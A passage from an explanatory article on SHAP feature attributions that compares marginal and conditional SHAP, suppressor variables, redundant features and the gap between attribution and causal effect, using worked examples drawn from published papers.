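The versions differ only when feature 2 alone is known. The marginal calculation fills in feature 1 with 0 half the time, while the conditional calculation always fills it in with 1, because feature 1 must be 1 as well.

Under marginal SHAP, feature 1 adds 1/2 in either order and feature 2 adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 1/2 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a SHAP value of 1/4.

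Janzing and colleagues consider it a flaw that conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature the model ignores. This credit doesn't violate Shapley's axioms, because the axioms apply to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when the ignored feature, feature 2, becomes known.

Rozenfeld gives the general formula for a linear model with two features. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their slopes are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the conditional SHAP value of feature 1 is

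$$\phi_1 = w_1 x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, w_2 x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, w_1 x_2$$

The first term alone is the marginal SHAP value. Suppose the model does not use feature 1 and has a slope of 1 for feature 2, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. For someone two standard deviations above average on feature 1 and average on feature 2, the model returns the average prediction. Both marginal SHAP values are zero, but the conditional values are +0.8 for feature 1 and −0.8 for feature 2.

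These conditional values make sense as a description of information. Someone who knew only feature 1 would expect a high prediction, and learning feature 2 would correct that expectation. But the values would mislead anyone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses.

### Overwriting a program's input

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but calculated it with the marginal version, which they treated as an approximation for independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one, and that researchers who tried to improve on it made SHAP worse.

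Their argument separates two things that usually have the same value. One is a feature of a person, such as their actual weight. The other is the number that someone feeds to the program. The person's weight normally determines the number, but an analyst can type in a different one. This changes nobody's weight, and it has no effect on the other numbers fed to the program, which still come from the people themselves. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution. If $\hat Y$ is the program's output, then

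$$E\bigl[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation is correct as a statement about the program, and the only causal fact it needs is that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues point out that they can therefore remain agnostic about how the features affect one another in the world, but for the same reason, their argument provides no information about those effects. They write $Y$ for the program's output and explain in a footnote that it is not a property of the external world. A reader who misses the footnote could easily think the equation is about the real-world outcome.

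They support their argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human movement. The experiments add little because the attribution they use as the correct answer is the slope times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional SHAP departs from marginal SHAP, but not which of the two a researcher should want.

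### When the same number describes the world

Suppose a model takes weekly exercise and body weight as inputs, but its prediction of sleep depends only on weight, falling by 0.05 hours for each kilogram. Suppose this is the true effect of weight, and each weekly hour of exercise lowers weight by 2 kg and affects sleep in no other way. Changing only the exercise input doesn't change the prediction, so exercise has an "interventional" SHAP value of zero for everyone. But if people actually exercised 3 more hours a week, they would weigh 6 kg less and sleep 0.3 hours longer. The SHAP value misses the whole effect of exercise even though the model's equation for sleep is correct.

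*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports the same result for an invented salary example. Marginal SHAP gives zero to a variable that is not in the equation for salary but can influence salary through the other variables.

The marginal value function describes an intervention in the world only if setting some features leaves the others unchanged. *FADO* (2026) describes the required causal graph as flat, with no arrows between features, and notes that the real process generally has a different graph. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise links the match between the marginal value function and an intervention to a graph with no dependencies among features. Heskes and colleagues show that the condition is slightly weaker, because features can be correlated through a hidden common cause as long as none of them affects another. Setting one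 feature then breaks its link with the common cause and does not change the other features.

That condition only ensures that the value function gives the average *prediction* after an intervention on the features. The value function gives the average *outcome* only if the model also captures how the outcome responds when someone sets the features, which confounding can prevent. In the hotel example, a model whose only input was temperature would give temperature a SHAP value of +12 percentage points on a warm day, although warming the town would not fill any more rooms. Even if both conditions hold, a SHAP value averages a feature's contributions over many orders of adding features, so it need not equal the effect of changing that feature while the others stay as they are.

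Switching to conditional SHAP does not solve the problem. It would give exercise some credit in the sleep example, but it would give the same credit if weight affected exercise instead, or if a third variable affected both. Both versions of SHAP depend only on the model and the joint distribution of the features. *FADO* compared three widely used SHAP variants on simulated causal systems and found that they gave very similar results. All three assigned substantial importance to a feature that leaked information about the outcome but had no effect on it.

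### Inputs that could never occur

Defenders of conditional SHAP raise the serious objection that marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur, as in the earlier table with the four bold cells. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional SHAP, argues that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two values come from the case being explained and the third comes from another case, the third will almost certainly not equal their product, and the model was not trained on any such input.

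The example with two features that always agree shows how much this can matter. The four models below all return 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so they make the same predictions in every case that can occur. They differ only when one feature is 0 and the other is 1. The last two columns give the SHAP values of features 1 and 2 for a case where both are 1.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
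|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1$, but 10 at (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 2.75 and −2.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the last row, the marginal SHAP values are several times larger than any difference between the model's predictions for possible cases, because they also depend on its output for an impossible case. Conditional SHAP doesn't use such outputs and gives all four models the same values.

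A researcher can learn little about the process behind the data from either column. If two features always agree, no amount of data on them can show which one matters. The marginal values reflect whichever formula training happened to produce. The conditional values divide the credit equally because the data cannot separate the features, so the equal split is not evidence that both contribute.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found that the problem also arises in a more realistic task in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each and explained a model that detects outliers. In their example, the correct explanation was that five of the features were responsible. Conditional SHAP gave those five the largest values, but marginal SHAP did not. It had created new outliers by splicing together features from different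 data points, and the model's responses to them distorted the explanation.

People can also exploit the problem deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on a protected feature when given real people's data but behaved differently on artificial combinations of feature values. SHAP's general-purpose estimator relies on such combinations, so its explanations made the models look fair.

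### The price of realistic inputs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but analysts have to model the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones. The explanation therefore depends on a second model as well as the one they want to explain.

Looking up matching cases in the data rarely works. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that when every value of every feature is unique, as is common with precise measurements, all features get the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Once any one feature is known, the only matching case is the one being explained, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over orders divides that credit equally. One can count nearby cases as matches, but then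 the SHAP values depend on how near the cases have to be.

Conditional SHAP values also depend on which features the analyst includes. The earlier fever and cough model returns 80 when a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and each symptom had a SHAP value of 30. If the dataset also contains a second, identical record of the cough, which the model ignores, the conditional SHAP value of the fever rises to 33.3. Each record of the cough gets 13.3, or 26.7 in total. Marginal SHAP still gives 30 to the fever, 30 to the first record of the cough and nothing to the second.

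Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general. They note that two fairness auditors of the same model could report different amounts of influence for a sensitive feature if one included a perfectly correlated stand-in for it and the other did not.

Rozenfeld argues that impossible inputs are a practical difficulty, which better data or models that extrapolate well might reduce, but that the conditional version is fundamentally unsound because it treats correlations among features as if they were causal effects. With two features, it averages the credit they should get if the first caused the second and the credit they should get if the second caused the first.

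The criticism is fair if someone reads the result as a causal explanation. It is weaker if they want to know what they can learn about the model's prediction from each feature, because correlations are relevant to that question. When the marginal version relies on impossible combinations of feature values, collecting more data cannot fix the problem.

Two of the researchers who made the original case for marginal SHAP later proposed a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the idea of setting the known inputs but average only over results that fall in a realistic region $\mathcal{Z}$:

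$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

This restriction prevents outputs for unrealistic inputs from influencing the explanation, if the analyst can identify the realistic region. But it can still give credit to features the model ignores. In the example with two features that always agree, the realistic region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting feature 2 to 1 therefore forces feature 1 to be 1 as well, and both features get 1/4, as under conditional SHAP.

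### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on what the user wants to explain. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data in the sense that it accounts for the correlations among features.

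A model that predicts death within five years shows how marginal and conditional SHAP differ. It was trained on a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. Conditional SHAP could therefore help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out.

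*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues for marginal SHAP using the example of a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down. The paper fits a logistic regression to data from a lending site, ranks each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, and sets up to ten features to their averages in the order of each ranking. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

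That result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression, moving a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value. The test shows that marginal SHAP suits questions about the bank's decision rule, but it doesn't show that applicants who changed these features would be any less likely to default.

The case for conditional SHAP comes from biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. When they ranked the genes by attribution, conditional SHAP had found more of the 40 than marginal SHAP at every point in the ranking. Conditional SHAP does better here because it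 spreads credit across correlated genes, so it can credit a gene that the lasso dropped.

This is decent evidence that conditional SHAP can help researchers choose genes for further experiments, but weaker evidence that it identifies causes. In the simulation, only the chosen genes and random noise affected the response, so no hidden cause could make an irrelevant gene look important. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to genes that are merely correlated with a causal one.

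Chen and colleagues did about as well as with conditional SHAP by applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours.

### More than two versions

Sundararajan and Najmi list several further ways to apply Shapley's formula to a model. Some researchers retrain the model for every subset of features. Others fill in unknown features from a single reference case, called a baseline. Averaging the results over many baselines drawn from the data gives marginal SHAP. Integrated gradients, a related method for smooth models, moves all the features together from the baseline to their actual values and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way.

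Shapley's formula and integrated gradients can give different results even when the baseline is the same. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero for both features, the total to divide is 216. Shapley's formula gives 170 to the first feature and 46 to the second, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

The usual uniqueness theorem does not specify the value function, so Sundararajan and Najmi prove a separate uniqueness theorem for the version with a single baseline. They favour this version partly because the user can choose a baseline that suits the question. For example, to advise a rejected loan applicant, the user could choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only features the applicant could change. But their theorem does not determine which baseline to use, and sometimes there is no obvious choice.

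Another variant draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks the correlations among the unknown features as well as their correlations with the known ones. This produces even less realistic inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP. Yet analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* study rated this variant the clearest, so the clarity users see in an explanation is a poor guide to whether it rests on realistic inputs.

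### What the software calculates

For tree models, the version of SHAP that a researcher gets from the SHAP package can depend on whether they supply a background dataset. SHAP's documentation lists "auto" as the current default, introduced in version 0.47. Under this setting, the package calculates marginal SHAP, which it labels "interventional", if it is given a background dataset. Otherwise, it uses a method called "tree_path_dependent", which follows the branches of each tree and weights them by how many training cases went down each one.

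Kumar and colleagues class this second method as an estimate of conditional SHAP, but note that it always gives an attribution of zero to features the trees do not use. In the example with two features that always agree, if the tree splits only on feature 1, the method gives 1/2 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, just as marginal SHAP does. A researcher who wants conditional SHAP for a tree model therefore cannot rely on this setting.

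For linear models, the version SHAP computes depends on the "masker", the component that fills in unknown features. According to SHAP's documentation, the Independent and Partition maskers give the interventional version, and the Impute masker gives the conditional version.

The documentation also makes the word "interventional" easy to misunderstand. The page on tree models states that this option handles dependencies between features by "the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* writes the marginal version with Pearl's $do$ notation. Neither description is wrong if the intervention is on the program's inputs. But a psychologist or epidemiologist who learned that notation to describe treatments could reasonably think that the software estimates a treatment's effect. Dillon and colleagues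 warn against that inference elsewhere in the documentation.

Researchers also use "interventional" inconsistently. Because the term already referred to explanations of the algorithm, Heskes and colleagues used "causal" for Shapley values that account for a causal graph of the real features. Taufiq and colleagues use "interventional" for the whole family and treat marginal SHAP as the special case in which only the algorithm's inputs and output matter. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, although the most widely used package calculates the marginal one whenever a user supplies background data for a tree model. If a study reports "SHAP values" without naming the version and the background data, readers can't tell what the values measure.

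## Do SHAP rankings at least show which variables are related to the outcome?

SHAP rankings do not reliably show which variables are related to the outcome. A feature can get large SHAP values even if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and a feature strongly correlated with the outcome can get SHAP values of zero. Both can happen even when the model is the best possible predictor, so better models or more data would not solve the problem.

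### Important features that are unrelated to the outcome

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. Sex then influences the predictions, and a clinician who sees this might wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk. Sex is a suppressor, a feature that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Paul Horst described such predictors in 1941.

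In the simplest version, there are two features,

$$X_1 = Y + S, \qquad X_2 = S$$

where $S$ is independent of the outcome $Y$. The best predictor is $X_1 - X_2$, which equals $Y$ exactly. $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$, but the model needs it to remove $S$ from $X_1$.

Suppose $Y$ and $S$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under marginal SHAP, the SHAP values are $X_1$ and $-X_2$, so the bars (mean absolute SHAP values) are 1.13 and 0.80. Conditional SHAP shrinks the suppressor's bar but does not remove it. The expected prediction given only $X_2$ is 0, so $X_2$ contributes 0 when it is added first. The expected prediction given only $X_1$ is $X_1/2$, which changes to $X_1 - X_2$ when $X_2$ is added. The SHAP value of $X_2$ is the average of its contributions in these two orders, which is half of that change. The bars under conditional SHAP are 0.63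 and 0.28.

A suppressor can even rank first. Suppose the features are two noisy measurements of the outcome $Y$, $Y + S + E_1$ and $Y + S + E_2$, and $S$ itself, which is unrelated to $Y$. If $S$ has a standard deviation of 2 and the other components have a standard deviation of 1, the best predictor adds the two measurements, subtracts $2S$ and divides by 3. Under marginal SHAP, $S$ has a bar of 1.06, while each measurement has a bar of 0.65.

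### Why a large breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading follows a simplified equation:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

$G$ is blood glucose and $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. $C$ is independent of $Y$, but patients who ate more carbohydrate tend to get negative Shapley values for it, as if a large breakfast made diabetes less likely.

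Consider a glucose reading of 125. If the patient ate little ($C = 20$), the equation gives an average reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the patient probably has diabetes. If $C = 60$, the averages are 109 and 149. The reading is now closer to the average without diabetes, which is also the more common condition. The exact probability is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr)$$

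where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. For a reading of 125, it falls from about 96% to about 3% as $C$ rises from 20 to 60.

The Shapley value of carbohydrate averages two contributions. If carbohydrate is added first, it contributes nothing, because it is independent of diabetes. If it is added after glucose, a large breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes because it could also explain the high reading. Glucose is a collider, a common effect of diabetes and breakfast, so this is the same pattern as with the car that won't start. The model is right to use breakfast this way, but it would be a mistake to read the negative values as a health benefit. Martin and Haufe's causal variant of Shapley values, cc-Shapley, assigns carbohydrate a value of zero.

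The same process can reverse the sign for a feature that is related to the outcome. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Body mass index has a positive association with diabetes on its own, but the association is often negative given the blood sugar measures, because a high body mass index partly explains a high reading. The negative contributions outweigh the positive one, so a high body mass index gets a negative Shapley value.

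Martin and Haufe also fitted a causal model to real measurements of eight proteins and computed Shapley values from data simulated from that model. The protein PKC on its own had a slight positive association with the target protein, but its Shapley values were mixed or even negative. This suggests realistic relationships can produce such distortions, though we can't tell from one dataset how common they are.

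### From linear weights to SHAP

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem before SHAP existed, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), which covers linear models that infer a person's mental state from brain recordings. Suppose one channel records the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, so both channels get weights of the same size. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of relevant brain activity would conclude that it was present at both channels. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue.

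In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition being classified, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Marginal SHAP multiplies each weight by the channel's spread, and the second channel varies much less, so SHAP would rank the two correctly, but the second channel's bar would still be 40% as long as the first's.

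Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with $X_1 - X_2$, the output equals $Y$, and the covariance of $S$ with $Y$ is zero, so the suppressor gets a value of zero. The method is designed for linear models.

Wilming and colleagues tested whether explanation methods, including SHAP, make the same mistake. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels, and trained logistic regressions to sort the images into two classes. The class affected only pixels in the left half of the image. Separate noise affected the upper left and upper right corners, so pixels in the upper right could help the model only by removing that noise. They used linear SHAP with the option for correlated features, which corresponds to conditional SHAP.

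In an example from Wilming and colleagues, averaged SHAP values gave substantial importance to pixels in the upper right corner, even when the model classified almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, they rated SHAP's ability to separate related from unrelated pixels as moderate. It did better than methods that shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy, but worse than the covariance method. The results for a single image are unclear because the paper's text lists SHAP among the methods that ignored the right half, while the figure caption lists it among those that did not.

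*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) later provided more decisive evidence. It derives exact formulas for a case with two features whose noise is correlated, one informative and the other a suppressor. Both marginal and conditional SHAP give the suppressor non-zero values whenever that correlation is non-zero. Under conditional SHAP, the suppressor's value also depends on the value of the informative feature.

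One Shapley method does give the suppressor exactly zero credit. It divides up the explained variance instead of a prediction, and calculates each feature's contribution as its weight in the full model times its correlation with the outcome, which is zero for a suppressor. But the suppressor gets credit again if the researcher fits a separate model for every subset of features. In the example with $X_1 = Y + S$ and $X_2 = S$, $X_1$ alone explains 50% of the variance, $X_2$ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. Shapley's formula then gives 75 percentage points to $X_1$ and 25 to the suppressor, $X_2$.

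*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that suppressors often conflict with an expert's expectations. An expert who checks a SHAP ranking against prior knowledge may therefore distrust a sound model or accept a false finding about the subject.

### Related features that get no credit

A feature can also be strongly related to the outcome and get almost no credit, because the model has other features that make it redundant. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 cases and nine variables, eight of which served as features. Leaving out the noise terms, the equations are

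$$K = A, \quad X = C - 2A, \quad F = 3X, \quad D = -2X, \quad G = D, \quad Y = 2K - D, \quad H = 0.5\,Y$$

Each variable on the right of an equation causes the one on the left, so $X$ affects $Y$ through $D$, and $H$ is an effect of $Y$. All eight features are substantially correlated with $Y$, and Vowels considers them all important to the system.

Vowels fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network, and computed mean absolute SHAP values for the last two. With all eight features included, $K$, $D$ and $H$ had the highest values in the neural network, while $H$ accounted for nearly all of the total in the random forest. $X$ had a low value in both models, although its correlation with $Y$ is 0.92.

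This is what a good model should do. The full equations, including the noise, imply that the best prediction of $Y$ from all eight features is $K - D/2 + H$. The table compares each feature's correlation with $Y$, as Vowels reports it, with its bar under marginal SHAP for this predictor.

| Feature | Place in the graph | Correlation with $Y$ | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | effect of $Y$ | 1.00 | 1.06 |
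| $D$ | direct cause of $Y$ | −0.94 | 1.53 |
| $G$ | effect of $D$ | −0.93 | 0 |
| $X$ | cause of $D$ | 0.92 | 0 |
| $F$ | effect of $X$ | 0.91 | 0 |
| $C$ | cause of $X$ | 0.76 | 0 |
| $A$ | cause of $X$ and $K$ | −0.60 | 0 |
| $K$ | direct cause of $Y$ | −0.59 | 0.64 |

$K$ has the weakest correlation with $Y$ but has a substantial SHAP bar, while three features with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value have none. Anyone who knows $K$, $D$ and $H$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from the other five features. Conditional SHAP would still assign those five some attribution.

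Vowels then removed features one after another. Without $H$, the neural network relied mainly on $K$ and $D$, and the random forest on $C$ and $D$. The neural network's SHAP values showed $X$ as important only after $D$ was also removed. The data and the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ were the same throughout, so the apparent importance of $X$ depended on what else the researcher had measured.

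Vowels found the random forest's results hard to predict even from the true graph. Redundancy between $K$ and $C$ may explain some of this. By the equations, $D$ and $K$ together explain 99.4% of the variance in $Y$, and $D$ and $C$ explain 97.5%, so a forest loses little by using $C$ in place of $K$.

A feature can also be related to the outcome in a way that the model isn't trained to capture. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one feature determines the average of $Y$ and another determines only how widely $Y$ varies around it. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average and does not use the second feature, which therefore gets a SHAP value of zero. For example, if a drug helped some patients and harmed others equally, a model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would not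 use a feature recording who took it.

### Testing one feature at a time

Vowels recommends two alternatives for researchers who are exploring a dataset. The first is to measure how strongly each feature is related to the outcome on its own, using mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, so unlike a correlation, it can detect a relationship of any shape. But it takes a lot of data to estimate well. For continuous variables, the sum in its definition becomes an integral.

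The second alternative is causal discovery, which uses algorithms to search for causal graphs consistent with the data, often by testing which variables are independent given which others. Vowels ran one such algorithm, the PC algorithm, on the simulated data. It recovered most of the connections but did not determine the direction of some arrows, and it linked $F$ to $A$ instead of $X$. This was a favourable test, because the relationships were linear, the noise was normally distributed and the dataset contained every relevant variable. A later version of the paper, *Trying to outrun causality with machine learning* (2024), published in *Psychological Methods*, offers alternatives to psychologists who want to explore their data.

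Testing each feature alone solves both problems described so far. It finds no association for carbohydrate in the breakfast example, and it finds all eight features in Vowels's simulation. But it misses features that predict the outcome only in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or. Toss two fair coins, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one lands heads. Whichever way the first coin lands, $Y$ has a one-half chance of being 1, and the same is true of the second. Each coin therefore has zero mutual information with $Y$, although the two together determine it. SHAP gives credit to both, as in the earlier example with coffee and morning types.

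Martin and Haufe make the same point with the product of two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but their example does not work. The product is 1 a quarter of the time, half the time when the first feature is 1, and never when that feature is 0, so the first feature alone is informative about the product. If the features were coded as −1 and 1, the product would behave like exclusive-or and the example would be correct.

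With exclusive-or, the first coin shows no association with $Y$ on its own only if the second coin is fair. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance that $Y$ is 1 is 40% when the first coin lands heads and 60% when it lands tails, so a test of the first coin alone would detect the association in a large enough sample. Real interactions will usually produce some association between a single feature and the outcome, but it can be too weak to detect. Testing pairs of features helps but can still miss some interactions, because three coins can be combined so that no two of them predict the outcome.

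### Importance given the other features

A defender of SHAP could reply that association on its own is the wrong standard, because the suppressor $S$ in $X_1 - X_2$ does carry information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. If $X_1$ is 3, learning that $S$ is 1 shows that $Y$ is 2. This holds in the population, whatever model is used.

Importance given the other features is a legitimate quantity, provided that researchers say this is what they are reporting. Ewald and colleagues distinguish three questions a doctor might ask about a biomarker: whether it is associated with the disease, whether it improves prediction when all the other biomarkers are available, and whether a chosen set of other biomarkers could replace it. The answers can differ, and they stress that no single importance score can be used to answer more than one of these questions. A suppressor is not associated with the outcome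 but improves prediction when the other features are available, whereas $X$ in Vowels's simulation is associated with the outcome but does not improve prediction when the other features are available.

Averaged SHAP values also don't cleanly show whether a feature adds information once the others are known. Shapley's formula averages a feature's contributions over many sets of known features, from none of the others to all of them, so it mixes this question with whether the feature is informative on its own. Suppose $Y = X_1$, and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. But if $X_1$ has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, conditional SHAP gives $X_2$ a mean absolute value of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for $X_1$.

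*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing conditional independence. Removing a feature with a high Shapley value does not necessarily make predictions worse, and removing one with a low value can. Vowels's simulation illustrates the first case, because nearly all the attribution in the random forest went to $H$, yet the best predictor would explain 99.4% of the variance without $H$ and 99.7% with it.

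The names of the methods can also mislead, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses for SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to predictive accuracy. "Marginal" SAGE sounds like a test of whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own, but it relates more closely to association given the other features. This is because it gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and a good model doesn't use features that add nothing to the rest. The value function of "conditional" SAGE can be used only to test whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own.

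A researcher can measure more directly what a feature adds to the others by refitting the model without it and comparing the prediction errors. In the example with $X_1 = Y + S$ and $X_2 = S$, dropping the suppressor $X_2$ reduces the explained variance from 100% to 50%. Reporting this drop alongside the suppressor's zero correlation with the outcome would show readers that the feature helps the model but is unrelated to the outcome on its own.

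## Why is a feature's attribution not its causal effect?

SHAP values depend only on the fitted model, the case being explained and the distribution of the features. A feature's causal effect depends on which variables influence which, and two processes can differ in this while producing the same data. A researcher would fit the same model to both and compute the same SHAP values, even if the feature affected the outcome in one process and not in the other.

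### A chain and a fork with identical data

Take two processes, each with two features and an outcome that are all normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the chain, $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $Y$:

$$X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + 0.6\,E_2, \qquad Y = 0.5\,X_2 + 0.87\,E_Y$$

In the fork, $X_2$ affects both $X_1$ and $Y$:

$$X_1 = 0.8\,X_2 + 0.6\,E_1, \qquad Y = 0.5\,X_2 + 0.87\,E_Y$$

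Each $E$ is independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the multipliers 0.6 and 0.87 keep the standard deviations of the other variables at 1. The earlier bicycle example is a chain (season, temperature, rentals), and the hotel example is a fork (temperature, season, occupancy).

In both processes, the correlation is 0.8 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.5 between $X_2$ and $Y$, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between $X_1$ and $Y$. Means, standard deviations and correlations determine a joint normal distribution, so the two processes produce data with the same distribution, and no one could tell from a sample, however large, which process produced it. The best predictor of $Y$ is also the same, $0.5\,X_2$, because $X_1$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_2$ is known.

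Marginal SHAP assigns $X_1$ a value of zero because the predictor does not use it. Under conditional SHAP, the expected prediction given only $X_1$ is $0.5 \times 0.8\,x_1 = 0.4\,x_1$. $X_1$ contributes $0.4\,x_1$ when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, $0.2\,x_1$.

Suppose someone raises $X_1$ by one unit. In the chain, $X_2$ rises by 0.8 and $Y$ by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the fork, $X_1$ influences nothing, so $Y$ stays the same.

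| | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value of $X_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP value of $X_1$ | $0.2\,x_1$ | $0.2\,x_1$ |
| Effect on $Y$ of raising $X_1$ by one unit | 0.4 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP matches the true effect in the fork but not in the chain. Conditional SHAP has a slope halfway between the two true effects, so it matches neither. A better rule for converting SHAP values into effects would not help, because it would have the same inputs for both processes and would therefore give the same answer.

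Heskes and colleagues derived these SHAP values for slopes of any size and showed that they are the same in all four two-feature causal models mentioned earlier. Bucur tabulates the results in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. In a similar example from *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), conditional SHAP gives equal credit to a root cause and the feature that depends on it.

Marginal SHAP would miss the difference between the two processes even if the data contained it. Normal distributions make the example unusually hard. If the noise has another shape, some algorithms can use it to infer from the data which way an arrow points. But the best predictor would still be $0.5\,X_2$ in both processes, so the marginal SHAP value of $X_1$ would still be zero in both.

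### What the data alone can settle

*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) describes this kind of ambiguity as typical. Observational data almost never identify a full causal model, and models that fit the data equally well can predict very different effects of interventions.

An example in *FADO* shows how large the resulting error can be. Two standardised, normally distributed variables, $X$ and $Y$, have a correlation of 0.6. Either $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, and the data are the same in both cases. Setting $X$ to +1 rather than −1 raises $Y$ by 1.2 on average if $X$ is the cause, but has no effect on $Y$ if $Y$ is the cause. A guess of 0.6 is off by 0.6 either way, so its squared error is 0.36. Any other guess is further from one of the two possible answers, so no method that uses only these data can guarantee a smaller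 squared error, however many cases it has. Someone who read the association as an effect would guess 1.2, and their squared error would be 1.44 if $Y$ was the cause.

This limit applies to every method, including those designed for causal questions. Such methods can do better than SHAP only by adding something to the data, such as an assumption about the causal graph or experimental results.

### Why customers renew a subscription

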